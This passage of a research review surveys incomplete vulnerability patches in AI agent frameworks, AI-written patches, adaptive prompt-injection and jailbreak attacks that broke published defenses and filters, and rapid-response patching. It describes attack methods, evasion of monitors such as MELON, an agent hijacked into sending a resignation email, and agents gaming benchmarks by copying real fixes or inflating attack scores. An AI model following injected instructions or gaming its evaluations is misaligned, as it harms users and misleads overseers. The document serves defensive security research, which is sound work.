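Yomtov's data cannot show whether patches became worse in 2026 or people became better at finding their faults. The reported share is the share of fixes that are incomplete, multiplied by the chance that somebody finds the gap in an incomplete fix and gets it into an advisory within 90 days. If 10% of fixes were incomplete throughout, the reported share would still rise from 0.3% to 2.3% if that chance rose from 3% to 23%.

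There is good reason to think that *q* rose. Pixee's *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week*, a security vendor's newsletter, reports that private vulnerability reports on GitHub rose from about 550 a week in January to over 3,000 a week by May. ITPro notes that the jump in broken fixes came in the same spring that Anthropic and OpenAI announced models built for security work, although Terra did not directly blame AI.

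More reports alone do not raise the share of fixes found to be incomplete, because they also lead to more fixes. The share rises if people also reread the fixes, which AI tools make easier. Patch quality may also have declined, since maintainers who suddenly receive five times as many reports have less time for each one. Both explanations fit the data, and both may be true.

Yomtov also found that fixes for flaws in the US government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities are about four times as likely to be reported broken as fixes for other flaws from the same vendors. He attributes this to exploited flaws drawing more researchers, who study the patch and find what it missed. If he is right, fixes for obscure flaws may be incomplete just as often without anyone having checked.

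The reported share is a lower limit on the true rate. Since *q* can't exceed 100%, at least 2.3% of the recent fixes were incomplete, provided that the later advisories are correct. The true rate could be higher by an unknown amount.

| Study | Starting list | What counted as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and colleagues | 8,100 patches, to March 2023 | A later change to the same lines | 5.9%, or 3.0% for apparent security reasons |
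| Qi and colleagues | 25,113 CVEs with patches, to May 2025 | An incomplete first patch, with the next one under the same CVE | 2.6% |
| Terra Security | Open-source fixes on GitHub | A later advisory within 90 days | Below 0.5%, then 2.3% after March 2026 |

These percentages can't be averaged or read as a trend from 2023 to 2026, because a patch could fail by one row's standard and pass by another's. All three methods also count unexamined patches as successes.

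### Replaying the attack and trying a second path

Testing patches directly avoids that last problem. *Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) does this for six flaws in four agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. It tests whether a boundary can look fixed when the reported attack is replayed, while the invariant, the rule that must hold on every path, still fails in the same version.

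The procedure has five steps:

1. Read the advisory and the code change that fixed the flaw, and state the invariant that the change should restore.
2. Install the affected and fixed versions separately and check which version actually runs.
3. Replay the reported trigger, using a harmless marker in place of a real attack.
4. Try to break the same invariant through a second path, chosen by reading the source code.
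5. On each path, also perform an authorized action that should succeed. This is the control.

Each test ends in one of three verdicts. If the control fails, the verdict is "inconclusive". If the control works, the verdict is "violation" when the forbidden effect occurs and "no violation observed" when it does not. "No violation observed" applies only to that probe, version and configuration.

The control matters because a broken test can look like a successful fix. If someone installs the wrong package and every request fails, the attack fails too. Garware ran the PraisonAI test through fourteen scenarios, most with a deliberate fault such as a missing function or a crashed process, and got the expected verdict each time.

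The main result came from PraisonAI, a framework whose agents use tools, which are pieces of code it loads on request. The invariant is that an untrusted request must not make PraisonAI load and run local code unless the operator has allowed it. The fix for CVE-2026-40287 added a check for an opt-in setting in two places where the program loads tools. A third place, which lets a template override the usual tools, also loaded tools but did not check the setting.

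| PraisonAI version | Reported trigger | Second path |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

A vendor who only reran the original attack on version 4.6.31 would have concluded that the boundary was fixed. When Garware turned on the opt-in setting, both paths loaded the test file, which confirmed that the probes reached the relevant code. The gap in the second path has its own number, CVE-2026-44334, and its catalog entry describes it as a bypass of the earlier patch.

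Even version 4.6.32 may not satisfy the invariant. Garware mentions a publicly documented, unpatched flaw of the same kind elsewhere in PraisonAI, but did not test it because no fix existed. The successful result covers only the two paths tested, so a third could still be vulnerable.

#### The other five fixes

Garware tested the remaining five fixes, three in Langroid and one each in Agno and CrewAI, with variations on the reported input instead of a separate path. All five unpatched versions failed, and none of the patched versions showed a violation. CrewAI's patch uses the location check from the earlier file-writing example, and it stopped the probe.

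Whether a fix counts as incomplete can depend on how the flaw is defined, as with one of the Langroid fixes. Garware's probe also succeeded in older releases that had already received security patches. Those patches covered Langroid's default mode, but the probe used a separate trusted mode, which only a later advisory treated as vulnerable. Garware therefore does not count the older patches as incomplete, though a user who had assumed they covered every mode might reasonably disagree.

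The tests also revealed mistakes about which release contained a fix. PraisonAI's advisory history lists 4.5.139 as the version that fixed the first flaw, but the new check is missing from that released package and first appears in 4.5.140. For CrewAI, outside databases listed every release after 1.10.2rc1 as safe based on an inference, but 1.11.0 was still vulnerable. Even with a sound patch, users who relied on this information could have installed a vulnerable version and thought they were protected.

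#### What six fixes can establish

Garware does not estimate how common incomplete fixes are, and the sample could not support an estimate. Garware chose the six flaws by hand, partly because they were easy to reconstruct, and had reported one of them. Garware tested a separate path only in PraisonAI. Even if the six had been a random sample and tested equally thoroughly, one failure in six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 64% (95% confidence interval).

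The PraisonAI probe called the loading functions directly, so it does not show that a remote attacker could reach them. The bypass was already public, so the study shows that the method can confirm a known gap, but not how often it would find a new one. Nobody else has repeated the tests.

Vendors can still use the basic idea to decide where to look after the reported attack stops working. ITPro quotes similar advice from Yomtov, to look "just outside the diff", meaning at the code next to the lines that a patch changed. Garware did not measure how long this takes.

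### Patches written by language models

Unlike patch records, tests of AI-written patches give every patch the same scrutiny, because the researchers choose the bugs before any patch exists. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 historical bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, and had a coding agent repair each one with three Claude models.

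They checked each patch in four ways. The program had to build, and the input or test program that triggered the bug had to run ten times without the same failure. The project's existing tests had to pass. Finally, the researchers ran tests that the agent had not seen, which the maintainers wrote for their own fix. These hidden tests check whether the program behaves as the maintainers intended on inputs close to the one in the report.

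| Model | Reported crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Opus 4.7, the newest model in the test, 101 patches stopped the crash, but 33 of those failed the maintainers' tests. Nearly all the patches passed the existing tests, so a vendor that only replayed the attack and ran its usual tests would have accepted many patches that fail its own maintainers' tests.

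A patch can fail the maintainers' test without leaving a security hole, so the share that left one may be lower than a third. Le and colleagues give the example of a function in the programming language PHP that produces a range of numbers and crashed on certain mixtures of inputs. One possible patch stops the crash by rejecting some of these mixtures with an error, but it also rejects a number paired with a piece of text, which PHP is supposed to accept. That patch fails the test because it blocks too much. The published totals do not separate such patches from incomplete fixes, which block too little.

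The comparison between models is therefore better evidence about testing than about security. It shows that stopping the reported crash is much easier than producing the repair the maintainers wanted. The gap between the two was only slightly smaller for the newest models than for the oldest, at 29.5 percentage points compared with 33.9.

#### Showing the model the attack

Another of their experiments comes closer to explaining why fixes are narrow. For the 62 Go bugs, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.0 either a description of the bug alone or the description and the program that triggered it. With the program, the share of patches that stopped the trigger rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

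Seeing the attack mostly helped the model pass the check that used that same attack. Human engineers who receive a working attack with a report may also focus on blocking that particular attack, although this experiment did not test them. The effect also depended on what the attack revealed. For the 25 C and C++ bugs, the attack was usually an unreadable block of data, and showing it to the model made no difference to either measure.

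These percentages depend on the test setup. Telling Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the project raised its success at stopping crashes in C and C++ from 72% to 92% on the same bugs. In separate trials with looser settings, agents found the maintainers' real fix through a web search or in the project's version history and copied it. The researchers' standard setup blocks both methods, but other benchmarks may not, and their scores could partly measure how well an agent looks up answers.

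### The missing rate for agent sandboxes

None of these studies estimates how often fixes for agent sandboxes fail, and the general figures are a poor substitute. The largest group of failures in the Korean study came from memory errors in C and C++, while the sandbox flaws in the earlier cases were mostly in checks on names, paths and commands. The 1% figure for other languages is also unreliable here, because the study's method tends to miss a second path to the same boundary.

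The rate may be higher for sandboxes. Agents offer many routes to the same file or network connection, and vendors often patch sandboxes with denylists, which Yomtov found far more often among broken fixes than among CVEs overall. Researchers are also studying these products closely, which would raise the reported rate even if the patches were no worse than average. PraisonAI shows that a framework's patch can pass a replay and still fail, but one case is not enough to tell whether weak patches or close scrutiny would raise the rate more.

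To produce a useful estimate, someone would have to collect every fix to a sandbox boundary in a chosen group of agents over a fixed period, then spend equal effort trying to bypass each one. A sample of 100 fixes would narrow the range considerably. If 20 were bypassed, the 95% interval would run from about 13% to 29%. Compiling the list would be the hardest part, because vendors have shipped some of these fixes without a CVE or an advisory.

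## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defense

The model's training, system prompt and filters determine whether an agent attempts a sandbox escape, and a hole in the sandbox does no harm if the agent ignores the text that points to it. Researchers usually test these defenses by rerunning hundreds of known attacks, much as a vendor tests a patch by rerunning one.

Testing a defense against a fixed list of attacks mostly measures memory of those attacks. A filter that stored every attack text in a public benchmark and blocked exact copies would get an attack success rate of 0%, but changing one word would defeat it. Real defenses generalize better than that, but the benchmark can't show how much better. Its score is an average over the texts on the list, while an attacker needs only one text that works, whether or not it is on the list.

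The list of known attacks also tends to favor the defense. These attacks became known because they worked on older models, and developers may have trained newer models on them or on similar ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) warns that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

### The precedent in image recognition

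Researchers first learned how attackers adapt to defenses from work on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can alter a picture so that the classifier mislabels it, and for a decade researchers published defenses that others then broke. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered pictures, showing that an attacker could fool a classifier and its detector at the same time.

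Anish Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that many defenses relied on hiding the gradients, the calculations an attacker uses to find the most effective changes to a picture. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) recount in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that a few adjustments, such as averaging over a defense's random steps, broke most of these defenses. They add, citing 2020 work by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, that most improvised defenses eventually failed, often against standard attacks that already existed when the defense came out.

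Two approaches survived, both with limits. One generates new worst-case attacks throughout training instead of relying on a fixed collection, and it protects against the kinds of changes used in training. The other, certification, proves mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter the result. Most certification methods either couldn't handle large datasets or needed much more computation.

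The success rates in this section are lower limits on what the best attacker could achieve, because an attack shows only that at least that much damage is possible. An upper limit would require a certificate, which shows that no attacker can do more than a stated amount of damage. Certification faces major obstacles because language models are so large and text is so varied, so in practice researchers have only results from attacks.

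Text also makes attacks harder to automate, because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount as it can a pixel. With pictures, an attacker who may change anything should always succeed, so researchers knew that a test was faulty if such an attack failed. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't work for language models, where automated attacks can fail even when they may change anything. A low success rate may just mean that the attack was weak.

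### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defenses in October 2025. Some target jailbreaks and others prompt injection. The defenses belong to four families:

- Prompting defenses add instructions or markers to what the model reads. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
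- Training defenses fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe.
- Secret-knowledge defenses run a hidden test that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

All the attacks repeat the same loop: propose a text, score the result, keep the most promising candidates and revise them. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. A gradient attack used the model's internal calculations to choose words. A reinforcement-learning attack trained an attacker model by rewarding it for progress. In a search attack, one language model rewrote earlier attempts while another graded them. The fourth was a competition for human attackers.

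| Family | Defense | Result of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% success |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |
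| Secret knowledge | MELON | 95% |

The rows come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. None of the twelve withstood the adaptive attacks, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching did much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks for agents, the fixed attack's success rate was as low as 1%, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. However, the 1% is for Spotlighting on one model that already had MetaSecAlign's training. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same fixed attack succeeded against Spotlighting in 28% of cases.

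GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks better. The fixed attack never worked on it, while the search attack succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 75% with no defense. Spotlighting may have helped this model against a search of limited length. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would produce a high success rate here too.

How the attacks succeeded suggests why the defenses failed. Repeating the user's request does little against a text that presents the attacker's action as a necessary step in fulfilling it. Many texts that got past the filters were not obviously hostile, so a filter that caught them would also block many harmless messages. The filters already hurt performance. Protect AI's cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

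Attacks on MELON show that keeping a defense secret can add little protection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to planted text. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about this test, and 95% once the researchers explained how it worked.

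#### Budgets and access

The search attack could query the defended system up to 800 times in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. In the scenarios it broke, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across combinations of model and defense. After each attempt, the search attack received the system's output and, for the filters, the filter's confidence score. The reinforcement-learning attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts on each test item and had the part of the defense's paper that explained its method. Only the gradient attack needed the model's internals, and the researchers used it only against RPO.

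Attacker models sometimes learned to raise their score without achieving the goal, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. The researchers left out designs that set the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on those designs would certainly have failed in most scenarios.

#### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and they eventually beat all 40 challenges. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense.

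The researchers could compare people with the search attack on 29 scenarios. At least one person broke each scenario, while the search attack broke 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans, since hundreds of people could try a scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search attack did better than the other two.

In the MELON challenge, the defense reduced the success rate of individual submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode from 11.1% to 0.4%. Participants still found 69 successful attacks on the systems MELON protected.

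### Newer models and newer attackers

The systems in that study are at least a generation old, and fixed attacks have largely stopped working on newer models. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a standard fixed attack against six models in September 2026, with success rates of 0% on five and 3.6% on the sixth. They then attacked the same six models with a small language model they had trained to write injections.

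| Target | Fixed attack | Trained attacker, one try | Trained attacker, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |

The last column gives the share of 560 test cases in which at least one of ten attempts worked. The attacker had never trained against any of these models. SecOPD is a training method designed to resist adaptive attacks.

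Yin and colleagues' training results show that an adaptive test can also mislead. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and their untrained attacker had none against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. Two existing methods for training attackers ended at 0% against that model, which someone could easily have taken as evidence of robustness. The team then trained the same small attacker against an easier OpenAI model, a harder one and finally GPT-5.6-Terra, and it broke 45.0% of the test cases within ten tries. The target hadn't changed, so the earlier attacks failed because the attackers were weak.

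Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used stronger attackers in November, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Their swarm at Google DeepMind had 16 agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and a ranking of the best attempts, and each could make 20 attempts per scenario, for a total of 320. An attack succeeded if the target agent used a particular tool, with the right inputs, for something unrelated to the user's request. The actions were harmless, so the test measured whether a model follows planted instructions, not whether it can recognize a dangerous action.

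With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the swarm broke 99 of 100 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash and on three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It broke 90 on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 34 on Argon, the most robust target. Google's researchers had turned off the safety layers outside the Gemini models, so users of the finished products may have more protection.

Argon's measured resistance depended heavily on which model attacked it. In Google's tests, three older Gemini models never broke Argon in the first 150 attempts per scenario, while Argon broke 13% of the scenarios when it attacked itself. A resistance rate measured at release can therefore become outdated as better attackers appear, even if the model doesn't change.

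#### Web agents and filters

Web agents face the same problem with what they see on a page. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of agent in November, one that sees only screenshots and one that also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both ran on the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Attackers placed an ordinary-looking pop-up on the page. An attack succeeded if the agent then entered text on a fake sign-in page, granted a permission or downloaded a file before the defense raised an alarm.

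The adaptive attacker knew how each defense worked, but not its weights, and had up to ten tries per page. Its average success rate across the defenses was about 92% for both kinds of agent. It is hard to tell from this average how much adapting helped, because most defenses had already failed against the fixed pages. Without any defense, the fixed pages succeeded in 89% of runs on one kind of agent and 92% on the other. The effect of adapting is easier to see in the defenses that had blocked many fixed pages.

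| Defense | Agent | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshots and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |

SnapGuard did well on the fixed pages partly by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, which plain borders in some test pages triggered. The adaptive attacker could change the page's background, which probably explains much of the jump.

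The results on the fixed pages also suggest that defenses may memorize known attacks. Several of the same defenses had cut attack success to nearly zero on an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly stated the malicious task. Pop-ups that hid the task behind a routine notice got past most of them without being adapted to the defenses. When Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their own pages, it stopped every attack but also raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups.

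Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report one of the better results for a defense in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They tested filters that detect jailbreaks from a model's internal activity, against an attacker with full access to both model and filter. One existing filter's detection rate fell to nearly zero. Their own filter, which tracks how the model's activity changes from layer to layer, still caught 85% of attacks designed to evade it. However, the filter's designers ran the test themselves, on an old and small model, and many of the broken image defenses also looked good until outsiders tested them.

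### What repeated attempts add up to

Even a defense that stops 99% of attempts may not last long against someone who can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

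| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts below 1%, *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, would have to be about 0.001%. A normal benchmark is much too small to confirm a rate that low. AgentDojo has 629 test cases, and a model that resisted all of them could still have a true rate of up to about 0.5% on attacks of the same kind (95% confidence). At 0.5%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

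Success rates in a large public competition fell in this range. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The rate per attempt ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates shouldn't be used directly in the formula, because they average over people of different skill and 41 scenarios of different difficulty.

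#### When attempts are not independent

The formula usually overstates the attacker's success when some cases are harder than others. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, ten attempts would succeed in about 87% of cases, but the measured figure was 45.0%, probably because some cases were easy and others nearly impossible. For example, a 41% chance per attempt in 45% of the cases and no chance in the rest would produce success rates of about 18% for one attempt and 45% for ten, very close to the measured results.

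Repeating the same text also raises an attacker's chance of success by less than the formula implies. Because the model has the same weights each time, a wording that fails once will often fail again, and one that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on many others. An attacker who posts one wording where 100 identical agents will read it may compromise nearly all of them or none, while 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would usually yield zero, one or two successes.

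An attacker who learns from failure can succeed more often than a constant success rate per attempt would predict. In the DeepMind experiment, Argon attacking itself broke 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. At a constant rate, it would have broken only about 26% within 320. The swarm seems to have improved as it went, although with 100 scenarios part of the difference could be chance. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the researchers measured 90% after 320 attempts, exactly what a constant rate predicts.

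A vendor that notices a series of failed attacks can also react by suspending the account or changing the filter, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed or ends them. None of these experiments included a defender who reacted.

### Are the test attackers too strong?

The experimenters could make hundreds of attempts, saw the result of each and often knew how the defense worked. A vendor could fairly object that few real attackers have these advantages. Someone who plants instructions in a README, for example, usually can't watch a stranger's agent read it. A filter that can be beaten with 800 careful queries may still stop most of the attacks people actually send, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

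The researchers justify testing against a strong attacker by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system and has ample computing power. Some defenses are safe because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. A defense that can be broken in a day on rented hardware is not safe in that way. The researchers tested whether each defense works at all, and they say explicitly that they did not set out to measure how hard each one is to break.

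The attacker also doesn't need to practice on the victim. Anyone can install a popular coding agent and try attacks on their own copy, where they see every result and no victim notices the failures. Attacks can also carry over between models. Zhang and colleagues took web pages that had successfully attacked Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them unchanged on agents running Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. Average success rates were between 84% and 95%, depending on the model and the kind of agent.

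Attacks that take a lot of effort to develop therefore take less effort after the first use. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. In the DeepMind study, Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty list of strategies. The target resisted attacks in 35% of scenarios when the list stayed empty, but only 5% when the swarm could save each successful approach and reuse it in later scenarios.

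An attacker trained on one version of a model can also work on the next. Meta said that Muse Spark 1.3 resisted prompt injection better than version 1.2. Yin and colleagues had trained an attacker on 1.2, where it succeeded in 82.3% of test cases within ten tries. Without further training, it succeeded in 73.9% on 1.3. This is close to a patch bypass, but nobody had to study the new version to find it.

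There are currently limits to how easily attackers can reuse earlier work. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from the public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, so individual attack texts soon lose most of their effect. Most research teams also keep their adaptive attackers private for fear of misuse. The one open-source attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce succeeded in only 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with its usual outside protections on. A version of their own attacker succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 queries, far below the rates on unprotected models.

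Those low figures come from attacks with small budgets, and attack tools may already be getting easier to obtain. Yin and colleagues say their code is public, and the attack model they trained has only four billion parameters, small enough to run on a single good graphics card. For someone with that code, the main remaining expense is training against commercial models, and one trained model can then write new attack texts for many targets.

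## Fast patching as a strategy

Adaptive attackers have broken nearly every published defense of the model itself, so a vendor may do better to expect failures and repair them quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argues for this approach, noting that outsiders have broken some of the best language-model defenses within hours of release. A fully robust model might take a very long time to develop, and users need protection in the meantime.

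A vendor that hosts the model can apply a new filter to every user at once. Attackers often share jailbreaks that work, so one fix can stop many of them. If people use a shared jailbreak 50 times a day, blocking it after one day instead of 60 prevents 2,950 uses.

Most of the evidence on fast patching concerns jailbreaks, and less of it concerns prompt injection. Both attacks steer the model, as sandbox escape prompts do, so a better filter should also stop some of those prompts, but it can't fix a flaw in the sandbox.

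### The patching cycle

The full cycle has six steps:

1. Discovery. A researcher, an automated attacker or a program that reviews past conversations finds an attack that works.
2. Report. The finder sends the attack to the vendor, who confirms it.
3. Generation of similar attacks. A language model writes many variations that use the same method for other harmful requests.
4. Retraining or a new filter. The vendor trains the model, or a separate classifier, on these variations and on harmless requests.
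5. Release. The vendor checks how many harmless requests the new version refuses, then deploys it.
6. Renewed search. Attackers and testers start again on the new version.

Without the third step, the cycle would mostly produce narrow fixes like n8n's first patches. The variations should teach the filter to recognize the attacker's method, so that it also blocks new texts that use it.

Vendors often retrain a separate classifier because it is much faster than retraining the main model. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JailbreaksOverTime* that the safety training of deployed models is often months behind the latest attacks.

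### One example of each attack

Peng and colleagues tested how much protection a vendor could get from a single example. They took six known jailbreak methods, including one that hides a request in a cipher and one that builds up to the request over several messages. They ran each method on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The first set supplied examples for the defense, and the second tested the defense against the same method. For the third set, they altered the method, for example by switching to a different code, to imitate an attacker who modifies an old attack after a fix.

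The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind a filter that read every prompt first. For each jailbreak method, a language model tried 1,000 times to write similar attacks. The researchers then compared five ways of using the results, such as retraining the filter or writing text patterns to block.

Retraining the filter worked best. After seeing one example of each method, the filter cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) for attack types it had seen and by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15) for new variations. If attacks had originally succeeded 48% of the time, these reductions would leave success rates of about 0.2% and 3.2%. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, an attacker would then need about 350 independent tries for an even chance of success with a seen type, but only about 22 with a new variation.

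The text patterns also did well on seen attack types, with a more than 15-fold reduction after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on new variations. This is probably the same weakness that command denylists have.

Much of the benefit came from the generated attacks. When the researchers retrained the filter without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across seen types and new variations. With 1,000 generation attempts per method, the rate fell to about 1.3%. A stronger language model for writing the attacks also helped, but less.

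All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Retraining increased refusals the least, but the test favored it. Peng and colleagues adjusted the filter's threshold after training to keep the original refusal rate, and they took the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. They acknowledge that the filter had partly adapted to that collection. It could refuse a larger share of other kinds of requests, such as those from security engineers.

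The experiment also didn't include an attacker who studied the retrained filter. The researchers chose the variations themselves, so the 15-fold reduction measures how well the filter handled those variations. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how the system adapts may design attacks around it.

### Keeping a filter current

Piet and colleagues tested the strategy over a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, because people kept inventing new ones.

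They then retrained the detector every week on its own labels for the latest requests, with no human labels after the first month. With the detector set to wrongly block 0.1% of harmless requests, weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones, so the detector could recognize them and learn from the small differences.

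A completely new kind of attack breaks this process, because a detector that labels the attack harmless then trains on its own mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that attaches a suspicious text to known harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. It missed more jailbreaks overall (4.1%) but caught some new kinds that the detector had missed. The study assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it, so the miss rates would probably be higher against a determined attacker.

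Even if the detector wrongly refused only 0.1% of harmless requests, it would block 1,000 in every million. If the same traffic included 100 jailbreaks, the detector would catch nearly all of them, but about ten of every eleven requests it blocked would be harmless. Allowing 1% wrong refusals would block 10,000 harmless requests and reduce the share of jailbreaks missed only from 0.3% to 0.2%. A vendor that adds a filter after every report has to keep measuring wrong refusals, because small increases can add up.

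Attackers can also deliberately raise the rate at which a filter refuses harmless requests. In tests on an open filter, Huang, Chang and colleagues (*Rapid Poison*, 2026) corrupted 1% of the retraining data and made the filter refuse up to 100% of harmless requests of a chosen kind.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic run the cycle

OpenAI runs much of the cycle in-house for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that the company trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker can test a draft injection on a simulated copy of the agent and then revise it. It also sees the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders, so it should be able to find some weaknesses before outside attackers do.

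In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in an email the attacker had planted and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI says it also uses the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

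OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so it is hard to judge how broad the protection is. The company compares prompt injection to online scams and says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its stated aim is to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly.

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers that monitor conversations with its models, and Huang and colleagues report that its safeguards use the Rapid Response method. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic combined these classifiers with safety training and later analysis of misuse. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem, so this kind of defense takes a lot of labor.

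Anthropic also pays outsiders to search for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across many harmful requests. To test a classifier prototype, it gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. In a later program, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system it had not yet released. Testing before release lets the vendor go through the first round of the cycle before any customer is exposed. Outside testers of newer versions included British and American government institutes (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

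Even when a vendor responds to a report, the patching cycle can stall before the fix is verified. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying whether the final version worked.

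### How much work a new jailbreak takes

If fast patching works, each new attack should take more effort to find than the last. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the time its experts need to find them has risen for some models. The time to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

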